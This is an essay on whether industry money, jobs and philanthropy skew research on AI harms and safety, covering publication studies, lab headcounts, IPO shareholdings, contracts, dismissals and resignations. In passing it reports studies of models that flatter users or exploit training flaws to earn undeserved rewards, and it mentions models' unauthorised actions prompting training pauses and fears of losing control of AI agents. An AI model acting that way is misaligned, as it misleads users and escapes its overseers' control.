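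The comparison between tobacco and AI companies fails when it comes to their public statements. In 1954, tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to put people's health before every other consideration, while privately accepting the research that linked smoking to cancer. In its grant announcement, OpenAI calls AI alignment and safety a problem "of unprecedented importance". A frontier lab that warns of catastrophe isn't using the tobacco industry's strategy of denial, even if it warns out of self-interest.

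Another difference is that many of the funded academics build the technology, whereas the biologists who took tobacco money did not usually design cigarettes. An AI professor with a Google grant may have spent a career trying to make AI more capable, and might play down the risks even without the grant. Company money may therefore explain less of the professor's opinion than the tobacco comparison suggests, and ending the grants would do less to make the professor impartial.

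The largest alleged harm from AI also lies in the future. Tobacco researchers could compare deaths among smokers and non-smokers, which eventually showed that the industry-funded reviews were wrong. Researchers can't use such a comparison to check whether company-funded experts are too relaxed or too alarmed about human extinction. A scientist who asks for more evidence of catastrophic risk may be sincere, since there is much less evidence of it than there was of the harms of smoking in 1965. Casper and colleagues reply that waiting can still be a mistake, and point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its next launch.

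The comparison with tobacco is stronger for AI's present harms. Fraud, biased decisions and bad medical advice already have victims, and companies hold many of the records researchers would need to count them. If a company funded academics who doubted these harms while withholding the records, it would be acting much as the tobacco companies did.

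## Whether industry-linked research says less about AI's harms

Critics who say that company money softens research on AI may mean that researchers with company ties choose less awkward topics, that they leave harms out of their papers, or that they reach milder conclusions than others who study the same question. For example, a team with a company grant might study a chatbot's speed instead of how often it gives patients dangerous advice. The team might study the advice but never mention that wrong answers could hurt someone. Or it might find the same error rate as other researchers but call that rate acceptable.

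Researchers have done a fairly good job of measuring which topics industry-linked papers cover, but a poor job of measuring whether the papers mention harms. They don't seem to have measured the papers' conclusions at all. Most of their evidence concerns present harms, such as bias and misinformation, rather than catastrophic risk.

### Which harms companies study

Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison of company and university research topics in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*. They collected 679,919 papers from companies with AI patents and 5,265,419 from 100 leading universities, all published between 2010 and 2022, and trained a classifier to identify papers on "responsible AI", meaning AI's ethical and social implications.

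Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, 65.5% had published nothing on responsible AI. The 100 companies with the most AI papers also did less of this work, relative to their other AI research, than the 100 universities in the comparison. A keyword search and a language model gave the same pattern.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the content of 391 responsible AI papers that had only company authors with that of 10,408 that had only university authors. The company papers concentrated on technical subjects, such as explaining a model's decisions, and covered human rights and environmental damage less. Terms related to avoiding harm were about equally common in both groups.

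Part of the gap may come from comparing companies with whole universities. Universities employ philosophers, lawyers and sociologists, who would write about human rights regardless of who funded the computer scientists. Ahmed and colleagues found that company and university papers had largely similar themes at ten leading AI conferences, where computer scientists dominate.

Companies also differ in how much they publish on responsible AI. IBM, Google and Microsoft published on it at rates comparable to elite universities, and half of the 50 most-cited papers from three responsible AI conferences had a company author. The data end in 2022 and cover only peer-reviewed work, while frontier labs publish much of their safety research on their own websites.

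Strauss and colleagues compared research from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They included research from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. The companies devoted 16% of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for the universities.

Strauss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that companies severely neglect the risks that appear once people use AI. By their count, 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. The table converts their counts into rates. Its last column gives the share of each area's papers, from companies and universities together, that Strauss and colleagues classed as safety or reliability research.

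| Area | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 | 38% |
| Finance | 6 | 10 | 18% |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 | 28% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 | 38% |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 | 85% |
| False answers and coding errors | 16 | 8 | 55% |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 | 94% |

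Universities lead companies by the most in medicine, misinformation and finance, where most of the papers aren't safety research. Strauss and colleagues found the medical papers by searching for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so a paper on using AI to summarise hospital notes would count as work on a high-risk area. Companies published about twice as often as universities on false answers and coding errors, which are defects in their own products. The gap between 4% and 6% is therefore weak evidence that companies avoid studying harm.

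The table is better evidence that researchers in general neglect some harms than that industry-linked researchers neglect them more. Only 22 papers dealt with persuasion, flattery and similar effects on users, and none of them covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

Bias is a clearer case of companies choosing different topics. Strauss and colleagues report that only academics still pay attention to it, while companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release. They blame both commercial pressure and the labs' preoccupation with existential risk. It is hard to tell these explanations apart using only a list of papers. A researcher might prioritize existential risk over biased hiring because they sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone, or because their employer sells hiring software.

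### The social media comparison

The best-measured related case is social media research. A January 2026 study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of 295 articles in leading journals had at least one author with recent company ties. Readers of the articles could have discovered fewer than half of those ties.

| What the study looked for | Share of articles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% | 5–12% |
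| A declared competing interest | 13% | 10–17% |
| A company tie visible anywhere in the article | 20% | 15–25% |
| A recent company tie found in public data | 49% | 43–55% |
| An academic editor with a recent company tie | 35% | 27–42% |
| A tied author, a tied editor or both | 66% | 58–73% |

The editor row covers only the 167 articles for which Bak-Coleman and colleagues could identify an academic editor. "Recent" means within the journal's own disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. In 227 of the articles, the authors explicitly declared no competing interests, but 42% of those articles had a tie.

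A small group of scientists receives most of the support. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author had received money from a company or worked with its staff, counting each company separately. The average was 1.3 years and the maximum was 33. Authors with many such years were only slightly more likely to disclose a tie in a given paper than authors with one (about 58% compared with 52%).

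Editors and peer reviewers have industry ties too. About a third of the 80 academic editors had one, and the published articles disclosed none of these ties. Editors with ties judged work by their own current or recent co-authors in 11% of the cases they handled, which no editor without ties did. Of 82 peer reviewers who had agreed to be named, 30% had recent ties.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate from these figures that about 80% of the articles had an author, editor or reviewer with a company tie. The estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers are as likely to have ties as the few who gave their names. It also counts an article as tied if one reviewer once wrote a paper with a Google employee.

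The psychologist Sander van der Linden objects that co-authorship is too strict a test. The objection has some merit, because collaboration was the most common kind of tie in the study, and a joint paper may not bring an academic any money. But a joint paper can still create dependence, because it may give the academic data that the company can refuse to share next time.

The study also misses many financial ties, since it doesn't cover consulting or shares, and public records missed most of the editors' company funding. Counting only money and employment would give a figure below 49%, but it would probably be too low. The 49% is best read as the share of articles whose authors had some recent working relationship with a company, rather than the share with authors on a company's payroll.

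Bak-Coleman and colleagues also checked whether researchers with industry ties study different topics from other researchers. They sorted the articles into five clusters by the sources each article cited. Industry ties were unusually common in a cluster on the spread of misinformation, which leaned towards experiments on why people share false headlines. They were unusually rare in a cluster on platform dynamics, the research most likely to reveal harm from the platforms' design.

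One would expect this if company support moved attention from the product to its users. In an earlier paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which produced a study arguing that users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarization.

The other three clusters, mental health, political behaviour and social networks, fit this explanation less well because ties were about as common in them as average. Harming young people's mental health is one of the most damaging accusations against these companies, so a company that steered scientists away from awkward subjects would have had a strong reason to start with that one. It could still have favoured less threatening questions within the subject, but the clusters are too broad to show this.

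The study can't separate selection from influence either. Other researchers can't easily recheck the ties, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues withheld the data to protect the people in it. The team is unusually frank about its own ties. One member was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money, and two belong to a research centre that has taken funding and cloud credits from Microsoft.

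### How often papers mention harm

Studies of whether papers mention harm are older and cruder, and none describes the field today. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) reports a study by Birhane and colleagues of 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, all from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of these, 98 mentioned no potential for harm. This shows how little the field discussed harm, but with only two papers that mentioned it, the study can't show that companies discussed it less.

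In a much larger study, *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) did compare the two groups. They searched 10,772 conference papers from 2015 to 2019 for terms such as "fairness", "privacy", "security" and "ethic". The shares of company and university papers that used such terms differed by only 3.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.0). Hagendorff and Meding reject the idea that academia is ethically superior.

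A word count is weak evidence for that conclusion. The search included reference lists, so a paper could count because it cited another paper with "fairness" in the title. A paper about improving security counted the same as one about a security risk. The groups also overlap, since 15–20% of the purely academic papers had a company's name in their acknowledgements. If company support makes authors say less about harm, it would have affected some of the academic papers too.

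NeurIPS accidentally created a better test in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Authors who thought the requirement didn't apply to their work could say so. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 papers and compared authors by affiliation.

| Authors | Papers | Share that opted out of discussing impact |
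|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 1,163 | 11% |
| Companies only | 122 | 7% |
| Both | 613 | 9% |

Company authors were slightly more willing to write a statement, but the difference is only about five papers. Eight company papers opted out, and at the universities' rate, about 13 would have. The papers' subjects may also explain the difference. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications, and companies may write less theory.

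Authors can write a statement without admitting a harm. Across all the papers, Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 words per statement meaning something like "positive" and 3.6 meaning something like "negative". They didn't report these counts separately for companies and universities. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. One paper is weak evidence about companies in general, but it shows that company authors sometimes discuss harms in detail.

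Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Bias or fairness came up in 24% of them, privacy in 19% and effects on jobs in 6%. Some authors wrote only about benefits, and some denied that their work could do any harm. Others added a brief warning at the end that somebody might misuse it. Nanayakkara and colleagues didn't compare authors by affiliation.

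Somebody could still compare the 2020 NeurIPS statements by affiliation. Ashurst and colleagues published the statements with the authors' affiliations, and Nanayakkara and colleagues categorized their contents. A few readers who didn't know who had written each statement could score how seriously it treats harm, then compare the scores by affiliation within each subject area. This would be cheap, but it would only describe what researchers wrote in 2020, because NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021.

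### Labs that publish bad news about themselves

Frontier labs publish alarming findings about their own models, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that companies hide harm. Strauss and colleagues point to a 2025 report in which Anthropic described people using its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots. Anthropic's researchers have also published studies of models that flatter users or that exploit flaws in their training to earn undeserved rewards.

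These publications disprove the crudest accusation, that company research never reports harm. They don't show that it reports harm as often or as plainly as independent research would, because outsiders see only what a lab releases. Suppose one lab finds five serious problems and publishes all five, while another finds twenty and publishes the five least embarrassing. The two labs would look equally candid. A lab could make its candour easier to judge by announcing its planned tests in advance, so that outsiders would notice any missing results.

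Some bad news also does less harm to the company that publishes it. Readers of a report about criminals who misuse Claude also learn that Anthropic catches criminals and that its model is good enough for criminals to want. A report that a chatbot's most profitable features make its users lonelier would have no such benefit for the company. Strauss and colleagues say that AI companies' occasional risk disclosures focus almost exclusively on malicious use and ignore profit-driven uses that may be just as harmful. This focus puts the blame on users rather than on the product, as in the false-headline experiments.

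Findings about dangerous capabilities are harder to interpret. They could scare off customers and invite regulation, which would make them more credible because the lab would be reporting them against its own interest. They could also advertise a powerful product or support rules that suit the lab. It would help to compare them with what researchers without industry ties concluded from the same test on the same model, but there may be no such researchers if the model is unreleased.

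### Do tied researchers reach milder conclusions?

Comparing papers that ask the same question would give the clearest evidence that funding affects conclusions. Researchers have done this for sugary drinks, but no study appears to have done it for AI's harms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues leave comparing findings within a topic to future work, and Bosten and Kleinberg, who counted company ties in language research, say the implications are "yet to be determined". Gnewuch and Ruas measured how often other papers cite company-funded work, which doesn't show its conclusions about harm.

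Research on AI coding tools may be the closest to a matched comparison. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of that research, flags studies by organisations with a commercial interest and relies on independent ones where it can. GitHub, for example, funded studies of its own coding assistant, Copilot, and the review considers those studies rigorous. Comparing the flagged studies with independent ones could show whether vendors find larger productivity gains. But that would be a funding effect on claims about benefits, and companies might behave differently when the question is harm.

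A study that could settle the matter for AI's harms might work like this:

1. Choose several questions whose answers could embarrass a company, such as how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice, and fix the rules for including papers in advance.
2. Collect every journal article, preprint and company report that answers one of them. Group these by the model tested, because a newer model may make fewer mistakes.
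3. Search CVs as well as public records for the authors' ties, and record grants, jobs, computing credits and joint papers separately.
4. Remove the authors' names and affiliations. Ask one set of readers to rate how serious the measured harm is, and another to rate how serious the paper's conclusion makes it sound.
5. Compare papers with and without ties, first using all the papers on a question and then only those that used the same method.

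If researchers recorded each type of industry tie separately, readers could see whether joint papers matter as much as grants, which would answer van der Linden's objection. If they also rated results and conclusions separately, readers could see whether authors with industry ties describe the same error rate more gently. This is plausible because Cochrane found that conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored drug and device studies.

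Both comparisons in the last step are necessary. If companies favour researchers whose methods make chatbots look safer, comparing only papers that use the same method would miss this effect of funding. Comparing all the papers would capture it, but might also pick up differences in method that have nothing to do with funding.

The readers should also be able to rate a conclusion as too alarming. Some critics accuse the labs of exaggerating catastrophic risk, and a study designed to detect only reassurance would miss such exaggeration. The same study could find that authors with industry ties are less alarmed than other authors about bias but more alarmed about loss of control.

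Such a study would need many papers. Suppose the true rates at which papers conclude that a harm is serious are 50% for untied papers and 35% for tied ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the study would need about 170 papers in each group. If the rate for tied papers were 20%, about 40 in each group would be enough. The 22 papers that Strauss and colleagues found on persuasion, flattery and similar effects would be too few in either case. So a matched study could work for well-researched subjects, but not yet for some of the harms that companies may have the strongest reasons to play down.

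Even a clear difference between industry-linked and other research wouldn't show whether company money influences researchers' conclusions or companies choose researchers who already hold those views. A programme with both company and public money, and more good applicants than it could support, could help separate the two explanations by drawing lots to decide which researchers got which kind of money. If the two groups later reached different conclusions about the same questions, the source of the money would be the likely cause. However, the lottery would measure only influence, because the company would no longer choose whom it funds.

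## AI companies as the main employers of safety researchers

A job ties a researcher to a funder more closely than a grant does. Safety researchers at frontier labs depend on one company for their pay, their shares, the models they study and permission to publish. Their public disagreements with employers are mostly about catastrophic risk. The available headcounts don't show that the labs employ most of the field, though the labs' prominence in the debate over catastrophic risk may give that impression.

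### How many safety researchers work at the labs

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed count. It lists 67 active organisations with the equivalent of about 604 full-time technical safety researchers, who study how to make AI systems safe rather than how to govern them. Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, together 15% of the total. The UK's AI Security Institute had 50, more than any one of these companies.

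The count's author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made an "intuitive guess" for each organisation. Some readers thought the figures for the labs were too low. One said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and the author accepted that the count might have missed some of the labs' recent growth.

A March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), gives a much higher estimate, based on a rough tally of safety staff at the labs. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the tally came to about 373 full-time staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, about 13 times the 2025 figure. Hiring is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Olson probably used a broader definition, which might include people who build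 safeguards into products or write policy.

The table combines the two counts. It keeps the 2025 figure for everyone outside the labs.

| Assumption about the labs | At labs | Elsewhere | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 count is right | 90 | 514 | 15% |
| The 2025 count found only half of the labs' researchers | 180 | 514 | 26% |
| Olson's tally is right, plus five people at Meta | 378 | 514 | 42% |

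Even in the last row, which uses a generous count of lab staff and a strict count of everyone else, the labs employ fewer than half of the safety researchers counted. The companies could settle the question by publishing their headcounts, but when the Future of Life Institute asked in its 2026 survey how many technical safety staff they had, OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams without giving numbers.

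### How a job could change belief or speech

An employer can affect what researchers believe or only what they say. An anonymous survey might reveal opinions that researchers keep to themselves, but if the job has changed their opinions, the survey can't show what they would otherwise have believed.

| Tie | How it could change belief | How it could change only speech |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and shares | People look for reasons to think well of the company that pays them | They keep worries private to protect their income or their colleagues' savings |
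| Access to unreleased models | They learn things outsiders can't, but mostly from one company's evidence | They avoid criticism that might cost them a place on the best projects |
| Publication approval | They drop studies that managers would reject, and never learn the answers | They get the answers, but the company blocks or softens the paper |
| Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms | Outside experts can't correct reasoning they never hear | They can't give the evidence for a warning, or can't criticise the company at all |
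| Prospect of dismissal | New staff copy cautious colleagues and come to share their assumptions | They raise worries only with people they trust |

Researchers' attachment to their work can affect their beliefs, as money can. In an open letter to lab researchers in October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because it was too painful to accept that his life's work might do harm, *Bengio* (2026). Bengio was a university professor, so giving up company shares would not remove this kind of motivated reasoning in lab researchers, who may have both the shares and the attachment to their work.

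### What a share price means to an employee

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares. The average is about $44 million per employee if that total excludes the seven co-founders, but at most $17 million for the other employees if it includes them, because each co-founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. Early staff probably hold far more than recent hires, so a typical employee would have less than the average.

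Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Someone with $10 million in shares could therefore sell $1 million and keep $9 million. If the price then fell by 20%, they would lose $1.8 million, more than the sale had raised.

Colleagues' shareholdings may matter more than the researcher's own. Suppose a safety researcher's warning lowered the company's share price by 1%. A researcher with $9 million in shares would lose $90,000, which they might gladly give up to prevent a disaster. But the staff as a whole would lose about $2.3 billion, and the researcher would have to go on working with them.

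It isn't clear that warnings about AI hurt a company's share price. Anthropic staff said in September that AI might kill everyone, and the company still held a record listing two months later. Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks". An employee who repeats this in general terms is unlikely to hurt the share price, but arguing that Anthropic should delay a particular model could be much more expensive.

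Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that investors would press Anthropic if safety decisions hurt its profits. Anthropic has an oversight trust that can appoint four of its seven directors, but all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Tallarita thinks founders and employees could use this power to win a dispute over safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not give in to business pressure.

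The stock market listing could also make employees more independent. Someone who has sold $1 million of shares can more easily afford to resign, and each further sale reduces their financial stake in the share price. Employees also have a selfish reason to care about extinction, since they would die and their shares would be of no use to them. This gives them less reason to speak out than it might seem, because one person's silence barely changes the risk to humanity but may protect a large part of that person's wealth.

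### Contracts and publication review

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left after a dispute over a paper about the harms of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract the paper. Google said that the paper didn't meet its standards and that it had accepted Gebru's resignation. Gebru lost a job over the dispute, but the paper came out the following year, so the public could still read its argument. When researchers quietly withdraw a paper, the public has no such record of its argument or of any dispute over it.

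News reports in 2025 described tighter publication review at Google DeepMind and in OpenAI's economic research. Tighter review biases the published record if it makes unflattering results harder to publish than flattering ones. But a lab may also hold back a paper because it would help competitors, regardless of what the paper implies about risk. Outsiders would need to see the rejected papers to know whether the record is biased.

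Non-disparagement agreements can also forbid former employees to criticise the company, even using public information. In 2024 a dispute broke out over OpenAI's terms, under which leavers who refused to sign such an agreement, or broke it, could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares in this way, and dropped the terms. That June, current and former lab employees published a "right to warn" letter calling for more freedom to raise concerns about risk.

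Terms like these are especially misleading because they silence former employees, who would otherwise be the freest to talk. The public can't tell whether a former employee who says nothing is satisfied with the company or is keeping quiet to avoid losing a large sum of money.

Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. In the institute's 2026 survey, one company said it used no clauses that could deter staff from disclosing AI risks. Another said its confidentiality clauses could limit some public statements but not reports to regulators, and that it used non-disparagement terms only where both sides agreed not to criticise each other.

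Companies can enforce non-disparagement terms. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. Wynn-Williams was not an AI safety researcher, but a safety researcher who had signed similar terms would have reason to be cautious about criticizing the company publicly.

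### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside safety organisation. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

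OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company did not give a more specific reason.

Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak objected that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

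Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. Both could be partly true, because a company can have a genuine rule about sensitive information and enforce it more strictly against people who have become inconvenient.

The effect on other staff depends more on what they think OpenAI's reason was than on the real reason. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the previous week. If employees don't know which conversation with METR broke the rules, it is safer for them to have fewer such conversations. OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing secrets by using an invented example to explain the rule.

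METR would also suffer if OpenAI's staff became less open, because its investigators rely partly on what employees tell them.

### Warnings from people who still work there

Some lab employees warn the public without resigning. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team. Marks wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

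A warning is stronger evidence of candour the more it could harm the speaker's interests. Hubinger's 10% figure is alarming, but it fits Anthropic's public message. According to Bengio, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had themselves warned the UN Security Council by early October about the loss of control over AI agents. Hubinger's remark about Anthropic's lack of a plan is better evidence of candour, because it could embarrass the company in front of customers and investors.

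Hubinger's alarm is also unlikely to be a product of the job. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that Hubinger, a former manager, has worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before anyone got rich from language models. Anthropic seems to have hired someone who was already worried, which is a selection effect. The job may still have made Hubinger more willing to accept the risks of building such systems, and an estimate of the probability of extinction doesn't show whether it has.

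Marks also said of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff tend to own more shares, so if owning shares made people complacent, one might expect senior staff to be less concerned. But Marks's remark is one insider's impression. Many senior staff also joined because they were worried, and they may be less likely to be fired for saying so.

Concern extends beyond safety teams. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. That is over three times Olson's tally of safety staff at four labs, so most signatories probably worked outside safety. The letter is weak evidence that staff would individually criticise their own employer, because a joint letter is fairly safe to sign and this one called for a rule that would also bind competitors.

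### What resignations do to opinion inside and outside

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as careful. An Anthropic spokesperson later told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company was trying to get AI companies to compete on safety.

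Resignations can shift the balance of opinion inside a company even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, of whom 40 think the company reckless and 60 don't. Each year, 25% of the first group and 5% of the second leave. After three years without hiring, 17 of the remaining 68 researchers think the company reckless, so their share falls from 40% to 25%. If the lab replaces everyone who leaves with recruits who have the original mix of views, the share still falls to about 28%.

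The people who left are no more representative, since 23 of those 32 (72%) thought the company reckless. If the critics publish their reasons and the others take new jobs without comment, the public will hear only from the critics. Someone who relied on resignation letters would then greatly overestimate the original level of concern, whereas a poll of current staff would lead them to underestimate it.

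Something like this may have happened when Anthropic began. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early recruits then came from the AI safety community. Coxon, who worked at both companies, said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's had. One would expect this contrast if worried people had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, though a single person's impression can't establish it.

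Leaving a lab removes one employer's influence, but researchers who leave often take on other commitments. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, and argues that the public needs independent organisations to check the labs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded a company that sets safety benchmarks for AI developers. Adler told Nolan that many researchers believe Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Both may well be right, but their new work is more valuable if they are. Someone who has given up a well-paid job also has a reason to keep believing that leaving was necessary.

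Former staff's knowledge of the company also goes out of date. Coxon could describe Anthropic's plans in September with some authority, but will know less about the models it trains next year. Former staff can still usefully explain how the company made decisions and which promises it kept or broke while they were there.

### Should worried researchers leave?

In an October letter, Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argues that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. The chief executives warn of catastrophe but, in his view, have not acted as if they believed they could choose another course.

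Bengio has an interest in whether safety researchers stay at AI companies. The letter invites readers to help build safer AI outside the companies, including at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, which expects more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments. He is open about this interest, and he concedes the best argument for staying, that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

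Some safety work is hard to do outside an AI company. Researchers inside one can change how it trains a model, test safeguards before release and notice incidents that the company hasn't disclosed, while outsiders can at most ask for access. If every worried researcher left, the public would hear from many frank witnesses for a while, but nobody inside would be left to tell it about new dangers.

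Benton reports that many safety researchers also fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. The strength of this argument depends on the job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so leaving might slow that work a little if the company struggled to find a replacement. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may develop its next model just as fast and test it less well. Bengio could be right that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, even if models would be more dangerous without those teams.

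The evidence that staff can restrain their employers is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training after their models' unauthorised actions, and Nolan attributes this partly to growing concern, including the July letter. But OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Many of these warnings also came after the embarrassing incidents, which makes it harder to credit the pauses to employees.

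Staying in the job can also change a researcher's opinions. Coxon described an atmosphere "of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Such a person might still say in an anonymous survey that extinction is likely, yet no longer ask whether the company should stop. A survey of probabilities would not detect the job's effect on the researcher's opinion about how to respond to the risk.

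## The few donors behind nonprofit AI safety research

Researchers who leave a frontier lab to work on safety at a nonprofit usually depend on philanthropists for their pay. The biggest donors in the field are Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give mainly through Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Their AI grants mostly fund work on catastrophic risk.

### How concentrated the money is

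Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Some of these commitments cover several years, so grantees won't spend all the money in 2026.

| Grantmaker | What it is | AI safety, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
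|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Gives for Moskovitz, Tuna and other donors | $351m | Over $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises wealthy donors | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn | $35m | $20–40m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
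| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 figure, $34.92 million, is the total for its whole round, as reported in its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). About $29 million of that went to AI. Most of the other funders' figures are best guesses from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which bases its forecast for Longview on doubling the amount Longview moved in the first half of the year.

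Coefficient Giving's share of the field ranges from 22% to 72%, depending on the denominator. The bulletin lists 11 grantmakers with a combined total of about $554 million for 2025, including $400 million, or 72%, from Coefficient Giving. The share is 70% if Coefficient Giving's own lower figure is used. This total excludes governments, the labs' own safety teams and any other foundations.

Coefficient Giving thinks the field is bigger. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on climate in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, of which $168 million would be 22–37%. That percentage range is probably too low, because the $168 million seems to exclude Coefficient Giving's grants for AI policy.

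One way economists measure concentration is to square each funder's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result is the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. The bulletin's figures give 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. These numbers overstate how many independent sources of money there are, because they count every grantmaker as a separate one. For example, Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaker on the list, started with money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz.

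Coefficient Giving conceded that it held "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and gave an example of the harm this can do. It had been slow to see that more capable AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and it was glad that a small rival, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already funding some of that research.

Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. This implies that Moskovitz and Tuna supplied roughly four-fifths.

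### From a donor's beliefs to a field's opinions

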